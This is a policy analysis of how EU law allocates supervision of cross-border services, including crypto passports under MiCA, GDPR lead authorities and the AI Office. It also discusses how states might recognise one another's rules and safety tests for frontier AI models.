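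Article 4 of the E-Commerce Directive forbids member states to require prior authorisation for a service merely because it is online. General licensing schemes still apply, so a bank that operates only through an app still needs a licence. Under Article 3, the home state supervises the service, and other member states may not restrict it for reasons within the directive's scope. If Mistral offers a model from France, Germany must leave most matters to French officials. This rule does not cover some subjects, including data protection and copyright.

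Germany can make an exception for a particular service that harms, or seriously threatens, public policy, public health, public security or consumers. The measure must be proportionate, and Germany must first ask France to act. If France does nothing or too little, Germany must tell both France and the Commission what it intends to do. In an emergency it can act at once and explain itself as soon as possible. If the Commission finds the measure unlawful, it can ask Germany to stop.

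A host state that skips this procedure may be unable to enforce its rule, as the Court of Justice's December 2019 judgment in *Airbnb Ireland* (C-390/18) shows. A French hotel association complained that Airbnb, which ran its European platform from Ireland, was acting as an estate agent without the professional licence that a French law of 1970 required. The Court found that the platform was an online service in its own right, separate from the accommodation, partly because hosts could rent out their homes without it and set their own prices. France had never notified the Commission and Ireland that it meant to apply the licensing rule to the company, so the Court held that Airbnb could resist the rule in a French criminal case, even though the law was 30 years older than the directive.

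In *Google Ireland v KommAustria* (C-376/22), the Court ruled in November 2023 that a host state can use the exception only against a given service. It cannot apply general rules for a whole category of providers to companies from other member states, because each company would then have to obey both its home state and every host state. The case concerned an Austrian law that required large communication platforms to set up complaint systems for illegal content, publish regular reports and appoint a representative whom the authorities could reach. Austria's media regulator, KommAustria, had told Google, Meta and TikTok that the law applied to them, although all three served Austria from Ireland.

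In May 2024 the Court held that Italy could not require online intermediaries established elsewhere in the Union, such as Airbnb and Amazon, to enter a national register, report on their finances and pay a contribution to the regulator. Even a notification duty that would easily comply with the GATS can therefore be unlawful between member states.

If B is a member state, it could not lawfully apply either of its duties to Mistral as a general national rule. Users in B would then depend on the home state's officials, who may be understaffed or reluctant to upset a large employer. But the directive limits only national laws, so EU legislation can still impose the same duties on everyone. The AI Act does this for general-purpose models and has the AI Office supervise them, so no single home state controls them.

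The directive's preamble excludes services from providers established outside the Union, so they get none of this protection. A company is established where it actually carries on its business, not where its servers are. An American company can benefit through an Irish subsidiary if that subsidiary really provides the service to Europeans. If the provider in A has no such subsidiary, B can apply national rules to it that B could not apply to Mistral, as long as those rules respect the AI Act and B's trade commitments.

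### Draft national rules

Under Directive 2015/1535, a member state must itself notify the Commission of any draft technical rule on products and any draft rule aimed specifically at online services. It must then normally wait three months while the Commission and the other member states study the draft. If B notified a draft rule on chatbots on 1 March, it could not adopt the rule before 1 June. A detailed objection would extend the wait to 1 July. B can skip the wait for urgent reasons such as a serious threat to public health or safety.

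Italy submitted its draft AI law under this procedure in 2024. The Commission objected that some provisions overlapped with the AI Act, and Italy passed a revised law in September 2025.

In *CIA Security* (C-194/94), the Court of Justice held in 1996 that national courts must refuse to apply a technical rule that the government should have notified but did not. CIA Security, a Belgian company, sold a burglar alarm that Belgium had not approved. When two competitors said publicly that the alarm was unapproved, CIA Security sued them, and they asked the national court to stop it from selling the alarm. In 2000 the Court of Justice extended this holding to rules that a government adopts before the waiting period is over.

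This gives companies a reason to check whether governments have notified their rules. It may even help the provider in A. All the companies in *CIA Security* were Belgian, so the judgment did not depend on anyone having crossed a border from another member state, only on the defect in the rule. An American developer facing an unnotified Belgian rule on chatbots could probably make the same argument, although it could not use the E-Commerce Directive.

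Under the GATS, members must report significant changes in their rules for committed sectors at least once a year. They can report a change after it takes effect, and they can still enforce it if they fail to report it.

### The failed proposal for other services

The Services Directive also requires member states to notify certain new requirements for services that are not online, but they can adopt the rules without waiting for comments. In January 2017 the Commission proposed that governments should have to notify drafts at least three months before adoption. If the Commission had doubts, it could have made a government wait another three months and then issued a binding decision forbidding it to adopt the rule.

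The proposal failed mainly because it would have let the Commission block national laws. When a government ignores the Commission's objections to a draft rule for online services, the Commission or a company must still challenge the rule in court. Under the proposal, the Commission could have blocked a law before a national parliament adopted it, and the government would have had to sue to reverse that decision. Parliamentary chambers in Germany, France and Austria formally objected that this went beyond the Union's proper role.

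In January 2018 the Court of Justice confirmed that the Services Directive can apply to a town's zoning plan, in a case about a Dutch municipality that kept shoe shops out of a retail park. Cities such as Amsterdam also feared that they would have to send planning decisions to Brussels and wait months for an answer. The European Parliament and the member states could not agree on a text, and the Commission eventually withdrew the proposal.

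A national rule on the chatbot itself must therefore go through the strict procedure. If B instead regulates the consultants who visit offices to install AI systems, it can adopt the rule before hearing objections.

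## One authorisation valid in several states

EU law gives banks, investment firms and some other financial companies a passport, which spares them from applying for a licence in every member state. When a firm licensed in one state serves customers in another, those customers depend on the first state's authority, which their own government can't instruct.

The newest passport is for companies that deal in crypto-assets, such as exchanges where people buy bitcoin. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1114* (2023), or MiCA, has applied to these companies since 30 December 2024.

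### The crypto passport step by step

Suppose a company in Lithuania wants to run a crypto exchange at home and in Germany, Austria, France, Italy and Spain. It first applies for a licence to its home authority, the Bank of Lithuania, and describes its business plan, managers, finances and security. The authority has 25 working days to check that the application is complete. It must decide within 40 working days of receiving a complete application and tell the company within another five. If it does not reply, the company has no licence. The authority can pause the 40-day period once, for up to 20 working days, to ask questions.

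The next step is much simpler. Under Article 65, the company sends the Bank of Lithuania a single notice listing the five states, the services it will offer there, the starting date and any other business it does. The Bank has 10 working days to pass this on to the contact points of the five host states, the European Banking Authority and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national authorities and publishes Article 65 in its online rulebook. The Bank must then tell the company without delay that it has done so.

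The company does not need approval from the host authorities. It can start in all five states as soon as it hears that the notice has gone out, or on the 15th calendar day after it sent the notice, whichever comes first.

The table compares this with a case where each of the five states requires its own licence, under the deadlines that MiCA sets for the home authority. Day 0 is a Monday, and the company already has its Lithuanian licence. The table counts calendar days and assumes no public holidays.

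| Day | One passport notice | Five separate applications, all filed on day 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company notifies the Bank of Lithuania | The company sends a complete application to each state |
| 14 | Deadline for the Bank of Lithuania to forward the notice | The five authorities are reviewing the applications |
| 15 | The company may start in all five states | The reviews continue |
| 35 | | Deadline for checking that each application is complete |
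| 56 | | Deadline for the five decisions |
| 63 | | Deadline for telling the company, which may start wherever it has a licence |

The passport saves the company 48 days if the five authorities keep to their deadlines, or 76 days if they all stop the clock for as long as they can. Without the passport, the five applications could take 315 days if the company had the resources to apply to only one state at a time. The company would also have to prepare documents in four languages, and any of the five authorities could refuse.

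The company does not need an office in the host states. But a company from outside the Union cannot use the passport directly. It has to set up a company that has its registered office and does at least some of its business in a member state, is run from within the Union and has at least one director who lives in the Union. It can often choose the member state.

### Banks and investment firms

The older passports for banks and investment firms work in a similar way but more slowly. If a bank wants to serve customers in another member state from its home state, its home authority has a month to forward the notice. If it wants to open a branch there, the home authority can take three months to examine the plan, and the host authority then has up to two months to prepare. MiCA does not have a longer procedure for branches.

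Under Article 60 of MiCA, a bank can offer crypto services without a separate crypto licence if it notifies its home authority at least 40 working days before it first offers them. A notification is enough because that authority already knows the bank.

### Powers of the host state

Under MiCA, the host state cannot suspend a company just because it would have refused the licence. If Italian officials have "clear and demonstrable grounds" to suspect irregularities at the Lithuanian exchange, they must first tell the Bank of Lithuania and ESMA. If the Bank of Lithuania does not solve the problem and the company is still breaking MiCA, Italy can protect its customers itself after informing both bodies, for example by barring the company from doing further business in Italy. If the Bank of Lithuania disagrees, it can ask ESMA to settle the matter.

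These powers work well against a company that misbehaves after it arrives, but less well against one that got its licence too easily. Italy has to find a breach and give the home authority time to deal with it, while the company signs up customers.

### What a passport depends on

The host state can sensibly give up its own review if the home authority applies the same rules and is about as competent and strict as the host's regulator. The host state also needs to receive the company's file promptly, and someone must be able to overrule a home authority that is too lenient.

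States need common rules first, because a licence is of little use to another state if it certifies something that state does not require. Malta has licensed crypto companies under its own law since 2018, but those licences gave no right to serve France. MiCA later set common EU rules, though not for every company at once. Hogan Lovells' *MiCA CASP authorisations ESMA recommendations in peer review report* explains that existing companies could continue under national rules for up to 18 months, and that each member state could shorten that period. A company could therefore operate lawfully without a MiCA licence in one state while already needing one in another.

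The home regulator's deadline of 10 working days usually falls 14 calendar days after the notice, one day before the exchange may start, but public holidays can push the deadline past the start date. If the exchange sends its notice on Monday, 21 December 2026, it may start on 5 January. But 24 and 25 December and 1 January are public holidays in Lithuania, so the Bank of Lithuania has until 7 January to tell the host states. For two days, Italian officials might not know that the exchange is allowed to serve Italians. This defect is small, but it shows that the host state receives the file only for information and has no real chance to study it before the launch.

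The most serious problems have come from differences between supervisors.

### Malta's crypto licences

Malta, the smallest member state, quickly became one of the most popular places to get a MiCA licence. In June 2025 Reuters quoted a senior official who doubted that such a small country could approve so many companies so fast and still check them properly. CoinGeek's *French regulator threatens action over missing EU licenses* (2026) reports similar doubts about Luxembourg.

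ESMA had already begun to investigate. In April 2025 its board, which includes the national authorities, ordered a peer review, in which officials from other authorities examine one authority's work. The reviewers looked at how the Malta Financial Services Authority had licensed one company, unnamed in the published report, and supervised it in the first months.

According to BusinessNow.mt, the reviewers found that Malta fully met expectations for its staff and resources, largely met them for its supervision, but only partially met them for the authorisation itself. Several "material issues" were still open when the company got its licence. CoinGeek quotes the report's conclusion that the process "should have been more thorough" and should have taken longer. Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation allowing cryptocurrency firms* reports that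 the reviewers also could not see why Malta had not used the application to make the company fix its main deficiencies before licensing it.

That last criticism is the most important. A company waiting for a licence will quickly fix almost anything its supervisor asks it to. Once it has the licence, it can serve the whole Union while it discusses the same problems with officials.

The Maltese authority stressed the overall result and welcomed the review as confirmation that it was "largely meeting expectations" (MFSA, 2025). This emphasis had some justification, since the review covered a single company and did not compare Malta with other member states. An equally close review of a licence from Paris or Vienna might also have found faults. But Malta had enough expert staff, so its case suggests that a supervisor needs both resources and the willingness to keep an applicant waiting.

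ESMA recommended that Malta go back over the open issues. It could not withdraw the licence.

### The request from France, Italy and Austria

Two months later, three authorities that were receiving companies licensed elsewhere went public. Consob, AMF and FMA's *The French, Austrian and Italian markets authorities call for a stronger European* (2025) complained of "major differences" in how national authorities supervised crypto markets. (Consob is the Italian authority, the AMF the French and the FMA the Austrian.) They asked for four changes:

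- ESMA should directly supervise the major crypto companies, which the three called the only way to stop companies from choosing a country for its leniency.
- Companies that carry out customers' orders should use only trading platforms that comply with MiCA or equivalent rules, because some were passing European orders to platforms outside the Union.
- Every company should undergo an independent cybersecurity audit before it gets a licence, and again at regular intervals.
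- The EU should clarify how authorities review the documents for new tokens, and perhaps let companies file them in one place.

Otherwise, they warned, host states might have to use their emergency powers. Marie-Anne Barbat-Layani, the head of the AMF, said that France might even refuse to honour a passport. The Express Tribune reported that she compared this to an "atomic weapon" and admitted that it would be legally very complex and a bad signal for the single market. Refusal is mainly useful as a threat, because if France refused Maltese licences, Malta could refuse French ones, and companies would again have to apply in every state.

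### The proposal to centralise supervision

In December 2025 the European Commission went further than the three authorities had asked and proposed that ESMA supervise all crypto companies, not only the major ones, according to a note from the Council of the EU. The plan would also give ESMA powers to deal with weak supervision in other parts of finance. According to Bird & Bird's *European Commission introduces Market Integration and Supervision Package*, ESMA could demand corrective action from a national authority with serious shortcomings, and suspend a company's right to serve other states if the company had seriously broken EU law.

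The European Central Bank supported the plan in April 2026. Malta opposed it and suggested that other states were jealous of its success in attracting companies such as OKX and Crypto.com, according to CoinGeek's *ECB backs centralized oversight of major crypto firms*.

Lawmakers have since narrowed the plan for crypto companies. *Examining the June 2026 Rapporteur reports on MISP* (Huertas, Weiss and Schmidt, 2026) describes a draft from the European Parliament's economic committee that would make supervision depend on a company's significance. On 9 October the finance ministers agreed that only the most significant cross-border crypto companies should move to ESMA supervision immediately, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment*.

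Eunews' *Financial markets* (2026) lists a dozen governments that had called for safeguards against centralisation, among them Italy and Austria, whose own market authorities had asked for ESMA to take over supervision of the largest companies. Ministers also argued over ESMA's independence. According to UA.News' *Most EU finance ministers back ESMA oversight compromise*, France objected to a rule that would have let nine national authorities demand further consideration of a draft decision by ESMA's executive board. The final wording limits how long national authorities can delay a decision and lets ESMA act in emergencies. The Commission still thought the compromise gave ESMA too little autonomy.

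*El BCE quiere que la ESMA supervise el cripto europeo bajo MiCA* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that in November the European Central Bank was still asking for ESMA to authorise and sanction every crypto company. The Parliament has to settle its position before negotiating with the governments. Mondaq's *Auswertung Der Berichte Der Berichterstatter Vom Juni 2026 Zum MISP* (2026) expected the committee to vote in the last quarter of 2026, the negotiations to end by mid-2027 at best, and the transition to last until 2028 or 2029. National authorities therefore remain in charge for now, and most small companies would stay with them even under the compromise.

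### The lead authority in data protection

The GDPR relies on the home state in a similar way, though it does not license companies. When a company handles personal data across several member states, the data protection authority in the state of its main European establishment leads any case. Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok have their main establishments in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads most of the largest cases.

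The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute by a binding vote, normally within one month, or two for a complex case. A company with no establishment in the Union has no lead authority and may have to deal with every national authority.

The GDPR therefore has a strong way to overrule a lenient authority, which MiCA lacks. However, it originally set no deadline for the draft decision, and the Board can't vote until there is a draft. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. The figure is harsh because it takes no account of complaints that the Irish authority settled without a formal decision, but individual cases were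 also very slow.

On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, the Austrian campaign group noyb complained that Facebook was forcing users to accept personalised advertising. Ireland sent its draft decision to the other authorities in October 2021, more than 40 months later. The draft accepted Facebook's main legal argument and proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million for failing to explain itself clearly to users. Other authorities objected, and the Board rejected Facebook's argument. Ireland's final decision, at the end of 2022, imposed a fine of €210 million. The case took 55 months, of which the dispute between the authorities accounted for only about 15.

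The Irish authority challenged in court the part of the Board's ruling that ordered it to investigate Facebook's use of data further. The EU's General Court ruled in January 2025 that the Board could give such an order.

In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation on GDPR procedure that deals mainly with delay. From April 2027, the lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more in complex cases. Simple cases have a 12-month limit. The lead authority must also send the others an early summary of the main issues, so that they can disagree before it has spent years investigating. Under these deadlines, the Facebook draft would have been due about a year earlier. The regulation does not change which authority leads, and a missed deadline does not decide the case.

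In Malta the authority moved too fast, so deadlines would not have helped. A lenient authority can help a company by deciding quickly on its licence application, or by never deciding whether to fine it. A passport for AI services would need safeguards against both, because the same authority would license the provider and later investigate it.

### Home-state or central supervision

A passport can give a company the benefit of the most lenient authority in the whole union. Let qᵢ be the probability that authority i would wrongly license a dangerous service, and let there be n states. If every state decides for itself, the expected number of states that admit the service is

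q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ

If the company can choose its home state and knows which authority is the most lenient, a passport raises this to

n × max(q₁, …, qₙ)

Suppose that 26 national authorities would each wrongly authorise a dangerous service 2% of the time, and one would do so 20% of the time. With separate licences, the service would enter 0.72 states on average. With a passport, it would enter 5.4 if the company applied in the most lenient state. A central authority that made the mistake 5% of the time would let it into 1.35 states on average, even though it would make the mistake more often than 26 of the 27 national authorities. These error rates are invented, and the comparison leaves out the cost of 27 separate reviews, which a passport is meant to avoid. The 5.4 figure also depends on companies choosing their home state for its leniency, when many choose it for taxes, language or staff.

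The case for national supervision rests partly on local knowledge. After the October agreement, Italy's finance minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti, said that Europe should centralise supervision only where this adds real value, and that ESMA would still need the experience of national authorities. His argument is persuasive for a small exchange that advertises in Italian and has all its customers in Italy. National supervision also lets authorities learn from each other's methods and limits the damage if one of them is slow, though passporting removes much of that protection.

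Many systems divide supervision by the size of the firm. The European Central Bank directly supervises the eurozone's largest banks and leaves most of the others to national authorities. The Digital Services Act gives the European Commission the main role in supervising platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU, while home states supervise smaller platforms. EU lawmakers wrote that rule after several years of complaints about slow GDPR cases.

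### Why the AI Office supervises general-purpose models

The EU AI Act goes further and has the AI Office supervise general-purpose models, however small the provider is. These models do not need a licence, so the provider in A does not need a passport either.

The Act's preamble gives expertise as the main reason for the choice. Under national supervision, 27 authorities would have to compete with each other and with developers for scarce specialists. Local knowledge also matters less than in banking or retail investment, because a doctor in B usually gets answers from the same model as a doctor in any other member state.

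Home-state supervision would also have been difficult to organise. Most leading developers are American or Chinese and have no home state in the Union. If the Act had used the location of their European subsidiaries, Ireland would have supervised OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as it does the large platforms under the GDPR. If it had used the location of the authorised representative, a provider could have chosen its supervisor by appointing a representative in the country it preferred.

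A state with its own developer would have had the opposite problem, because it might have wanted to protect that developer. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the Act, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on the most general models. France was home to Mistral, and Germany to Aleph Alpha. The countries' position does not prove that French officials would have supervised Mistral leniently, but other member states would have had reason to worry.

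The drawback of central supervision is that everyone depends on one office with a small safety staff. Under the GDPR, an authority that cannot wait for the lead authority can impose urgent measures in its own country for up to three months. The AI Act gives national authorities no such power over a provider's duties for its model. If health officials in B think the AI Office is too slow, their national AI authority can ask the Office to act but cannot take over the case.

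## Recognition of another country's rules and tests

A passport works because every state in the union applies the same law. If countries A and B have different laws and no common supervisor, B can still choose to rely on A's checks of a frontier model instead of repeating them all. How much control B gives up depends on what it agrees to recognise.

### Test results, testing bodies, licences and whole regimes

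Suppose a laboratory in A has tested whether the provider's model can help someone make a biological weapon. Officials in B might accept the result but decide for themselves whether it satisfies B's law. They might instead recognise the laboratory and accept any certificate it issues after testing a model against B's requirements. If A licenses frontier models, B could recognise the licence and admit the model without making its own decision. Or B could recognise A's whole regime. Every provider that A supervises could then serve B under A's rules, including any that A adopts later.

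| What B recognises | What B still decides | Familiar example |
|---|---|---|
| A test result | Whether the result is good enough | A doctor who relies on another hospital's blood test |
| A testing body | The requirements, and which bodies qualify | The 1998 EU-US agreement on product testing |
| A licence | How the holder must behave in B | A tourist's driving licence |
| A whole regime | Whether to go on recognising it | EU equivalence for foreign clearing houses |

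Official announcements often blur these differences. TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), from a group of European and American consumer organisations, uses "mutual recognition" for agreements about anything from test reports to regulations. A government that announces mutual recognition may therefore have accepted only a foreign laboratory's test reports. In finance, the term usually means much more. Verdier's *Mutual Recognition in International Finance* (2011) describes arrangements in which each regulator accepts the other's regulation or supervision as an adequate substitute for its own.

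### Managed recognition

*Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (Nicolaidis and Shaffer, 2005) describes recognition as a transfer of authority from the host state to the home state. In effect, the home state's law applies in the host state with the host state's consent. The paper contrasts this with the American habit of applying American law to conduct in another country without that country's consent.

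Governments are wary of giving up authority to another country's regulators, so they always attach conditions, which is why Nicolaidis and Shaffer call recognition "managed". Governments usually examine each other's rules first and limit recognition to certain products or customers. They then monitor how the arrangement works and keep the right to withdraw. For example, country B might accept country A's tests for biological risks but not for hacking, and only for models that stay on the provider's servers. B could send specialists to watch the tests, and end the arrangement if A cut the testing laboratory's staff.

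Under world trade rules (Article VII of the GATS), country B may recognise country A's licences or standards without recognising every other country's, but it must give other WTO members an adequate opportunity to show that theirs deserve the same treatment.

Nicolaidis and Shaffer also distinguish between rules and checking that companies follow them. Governments can deal with different rules by agreeing on common ones, but they must still decide who does the checking. Two states could adopt the same safety standard for frontier models and each still insist on running every test itself. Unless they set up an international inspectorate, the only way to avoid duplicate tests is for one state to trust the other's tests.

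The EU relies on strong common institutions to make recognition work. Verdier contrasts this with bilateral deals, in which governments choose their partners carefully, enforce the terms themselves and often agree to renegotiate after a fixed period. His example is an arrangement between Australia and the US Securities and Exchange Commission. An early deal on frontier AI would probably resemble these bilateral deals more than the EU system.

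### The EU-US agreement of 1998

In May 1998 the European Community and the United States signed an agreement covering six sectors: telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another), electrical safety, recreational boats, medicines and medical devices. It took effect that December.

America and Europe each kept their own rules. According to guidance from CDRH, the medical devices centre of the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA), each side would assess products against the importing side's requirements. For example, an American company could have a modem tested at home against European rules and then sell it in Europe without another test.

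The agreement worked reasonably well for telecommunications equipment and electromagnetic compatibility, but not for electrical safety. OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, approves the laboratories that certify electrical equipment used at work. It insisted on assessing European laboratories itself, while the Europeans had expected it to accept the ones their governments chose. American laboratories also had little to gain, because European law lets most manufacturers of such equipment declare it safe themselves. The European side eventually suspended this part of the agreement.

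The medical devices part began with three years of what the FDA called "confidence building activities", but it never became fully operational. For medicines, the two sides planned to rely on each other's factory inspections. The FDA first had to decide whether each European inspectorate was equivalent to its own, and it did not finish in the three years allowed. The two sides rewrote this part in 2017, and by July 2019, 21 years after the signing, the FDA had recognised the inspectorates of all 28 member states.

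One reason for the failures was that trade officials had negotiated promises that safety regulators had to keep. If a European laboratory passed a dangerous machine, Congress would blame OSHA, not the trade negotiators. The European Community and United States' *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* also left regulators room to refuse foreign assessments. Its preamble ties recognition to confidence in the "continued reliability" of the other side's assessments. Under the FDA (1998) rule that put the agreement into practice, American officials "may normally endorse" reports from foreign bodies they have themselves found equivalent, but they are not required to.

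Cost was another problem, because a laboratory has to learn a second set of rules for the foreign market and a manufacturer may need a second production line to meet them. Nicolaidis and Shaffer report that the European Commission concluded in 2004 that "traditional" agreements, which recognise tests but leave the rules different, had proved unattainable. It preferred "enhanced" agreements based on common or equivalent standards. The Commission's conclusion is too harsh on the telecommunications part but fits most of the rest.

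An AI agreement would face the same difficulty. If A and B set different limits for what a model may reveal about viruses, a laboratory in A would have to test every model twice. The provider might also have to train a separate version for B, as Apple did for China.

### Foreign clearing houses

A clearing house stands between the two sides of a financial contract and pays if one of them fails. If a large clearing house collapsed, it could bring down many banks, including banks in other countries. EU law therefore lets a foreign clearing house serve European banks only after the Commission has found that the home country's rules and supervision are equivalent to the EU's and ESMA has recognised the individual clearing house.

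Since 2020 the treatment has depended on how much harm the clearing house could do in the EU:

- A clearing house with no systemic importance for the EU follows its home rules under its home supervisor.
- One that is systemically important must also meet EU requirements. ESMA supervises it directly and can demand information, inspect it and fine it. The clearing house can ask ESMA to accept compliance with comparable home rules.
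- If even that would not protect the EU, the Commission can refuse recognition for some or all of its services on ESMA's advice. The clearing house must then set up in the Union if it wants to go on offering them there.

After Brexit, ESMA classed two London clearing houses, LCH and ICE Clear Europe, as systemically important. In December 2021 it found three of their services important enough to consider ending recognition, but advised against it because the cost and disruption for European firms would have outweighed the benefits. The EU has since extended its equivalence decision for the United Kingdom to June 2028. It has also required many European firms to keep active accounts at clearing houses inside the Union, so that it depends less on London.

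A host state could treat AI models similarly. B might leave a minor foreign chatbot to A's supervisors but demand direct access to the tests and staff behind a model that most of its hospitals use. The London case also shows the weakness of this approach. As a host state comes to depend more on a foreign service, it has more reason to supervise that service directly, but its threat to exclude the service becomes less credible. The threat works best early, before thousands of doctors rely on the model.

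### The agreement between the United Kingdom and Switzerland

The Berne Financial Services Agreement shows that two countries can recognise each other's regimes without sharing laws or a supervisor. The United Kingdom and Switzerland signed it in December 2023, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers parts of banking, investment services, insurance, asset management and market infrastructure, mostly for businesses and wealthy individuals, who are better able than ordinary savers to judge a foreign firm.

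Suppose a wealth manager in London wants to serve rich clients in Zurich under the agreement. It notifies its own regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, which passes the information to FINMA, the Swiss regulator. FINMA lists the firm, which can then serve those clients mainly under British rules. Swiss insurers notify in the other direction before selling certain kinds of insurance to large British companies.

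The notification resembles the one in a passport system, but the two governments had to compare their regimes sector by sector and decide that they achieved similar results. They could do this because both had supervised such firms for decades and knew each other's regulators well. No pair of governments has comparable experience of supervising frontier AI. The most useful feature to copy may be the limit on which customers a firm can serve. B could let its universities and large companies use a model based on A's tests, but review the model more closely before allowing the programmer's triage tool to use it with patients.

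### Swiss stock exchanges and the politics of equivalence

Since January 2018, EU law has restricted where European investment firms may trade shares. At first, if a share was regularly traded in the Union, they generally had to trade it on a European venue or on a foreign exchange that the Commission had declared equivalent. In December 2017 the Commission recognised exchanges in the United States, Hong Kong and Australia without a time limit. It recognised Swiss exchanges for one year and tied any extension to progress on a much broader treaty between Switzerland and the EU.

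The Commission extended the decision once, by six months, and let it lapse on 30 June 2019 because Switzerland had not accepted the treaty. It did not claim that Swiss supervision had worsened.

Switzerland had prepared a countermeasure, and from 1 July it barred EU trading venues from offering trade in Swiss companies' shares. Those shares were then no longer regularly traded in the Union, so the EU rule no longer stopped European firms from buying them in Zurich. Trading moved to the Swiss exchange, and in 2021 Switzerland abandoned the treaty talks. In 2024 the EU narrowed its rule so that it no longer covered Swiss shares.

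The pressure failed because Switzerland could control where investors traded its companies' shares. Few states have such a defence. If B recognised A's safety tests unilaterally, it could threaten to withdraw recognition during a dispute over, say, steel tariffs, and the provider could lose its customers in B even though its model had not changed. A treaty that requires consultation and allows withdrawal only on safety grounds would protect the provider better, but it would make it harder for B to react quickly if A's regulator became careless.

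### Foreign testing bodies under the AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, organisations called notified bodies certify certain high-risk AI systems. Article 39 lets the EU authorise a testing body established outside the Union to do this work if the EU has an agreement with that body's country. The body must also meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

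With such an agreement, a laboratory in C could certify the programmer's triage tool against EU rules. As in the 1998 agreement, the laboratory would apply the EU's requirements rather than C's. The EU already has agreements on product testing with several countries, including Japan and Canada, but it would have to extend them to AI or negotiate new ones. There has been little reason to hurry, because the EU has postponed the Act's high-risk rules.

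Article 39 does not cover the model behind the tool, because the model needs no certificate. A provider can still include a British or American evaluation in its Model Report, and the AI Office can weigh it as evidence. For now, this informal use of foreign tests is probably more valuable than a formal right to have them accepted.

### Joint evaluations and the Paris declaration

Governments have started to work together on testing frontier models, but none of the main initiatives obliges one government to accept another's results.

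The United Kingdom and Canada come closest to stating recognition as an aim. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), announced on 13 October, promises work on "interoperable standards to enable recognition" of appropriate security practices. The two countries' AI institutes will regularly exchange information on models' capabilities, risks and evaluation methods. The commitment on testing is weaker, as they will only explore "coordinated evaluation activities".

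A wider group of government institutes, including those of the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and Singapore, has run joint tests since 2024. The group is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its first exercise used Meta's openly available Llama 3.1, and later ones covered several languages and AI agents. The institutes learned that small differences in method, such as a model's settings or the number of attempts it gets, can change the result.

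A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The probability that a tester sees at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt. A laboratory in country A that allows one attempt has only that chance of seeing it succeed, while a laboratory in country B that allows 50 attempts has a 64% chance of seeing at least one success. Both laboratories could report honestly, but B would be wrong to treat A's "no success observed" as equivalent to its own. Even if both governments knew the exact figure, they might disagree about whether the model is safe enough to release, because they may accept different levels of risk.

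Joint tests before release are even more useful, because both governments see the model in time to act. In 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But these tests depend on the goodwill of the home state, and the American government has since asked for models to be withheld from British testers.

The most recent commitment is the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Leaders of nine countries signed it on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and create a public repository that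 could include test protocols and results.

The declaration contains no promise to accept anyone else's tests. It is still a sensible step towards recognition, since B cannot decide whether to trust A's results until it can compare them with its own. A bigger limitation is that the United States and China did not sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did, so the signatories include American developers but not the government that regulates them.

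The World Internet Conference's November 2026 report similarly recommends joint evaluations first and mutual recognition of results later. Its index of 24 countries scores "mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution, and cross-border enforcement capacity" as a single item. Fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) have relatively stable arrangements in this area, compared with 14 for taking part in international bodies, standards work and shared evaluations.

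Even the low figure overstates how much recognition there is. "Relatively stable" means one of the top two of five tiers, and a country can reach the second without recognising another country's rules or tests. It needs evidence since 2024 of both cooperation with another country on an AI investigation or its enforcement and a ruling or decision about a foreign AI provider. It also needs either a channel for cross-border complaints or a review of foreign services. The top tier requires membership of an international recognition arrangement, but this covers the bodies that accredit laboratories and certifiers in general, so a country could get the highest score without accepting any foreign test of a frontier model.

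### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose a more ambitious form of recognition in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Its 12 authors included researchers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford and two Microsoft employees. Under their plan, governments would set up an International AI Organization to assess how well each state regulates AI. The organisation would certify the state, not its companies or their models.

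To certify states, the organisation would first agree on minimum standards with national regulators. It would then examine whether each state had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. States would pass laws against importing products that rely on AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those countries.

Trager and colleagues sketch standards under which a certified state would have to license:

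- the development and deployment of frontier models above a compute threshold, for example 10^24 operations
- companies that train models with more than a certain amount of compute, which would have to show that their systems are secure
- data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 advanced chips, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed AI companies.

Suppose countries A and B both hold certificates. B could admit the provider's model because A's regulator has checked it under standards that B also accepts. If A weakened its regulator and lost its certificate, B would have to close its market to the model, and perhaps to products that other companies had built with it.

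Small states could keep the power to impose penalties but ask the organisation to monitor their companies, so they would not need a large regulator of their own. This would be valuable for a country that has one promising developer but no specialists to inspect it.

Each country's regulator would inspect its own developers, as the American regulator would inspect American ones, and the organisation would assess the regulator. Foreign officials would therefore have fewer chances to learn how a company trains its models. The proposal also borrows from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose board reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Leading AI states would similarly have more influence than others, which would give them more reason to join.

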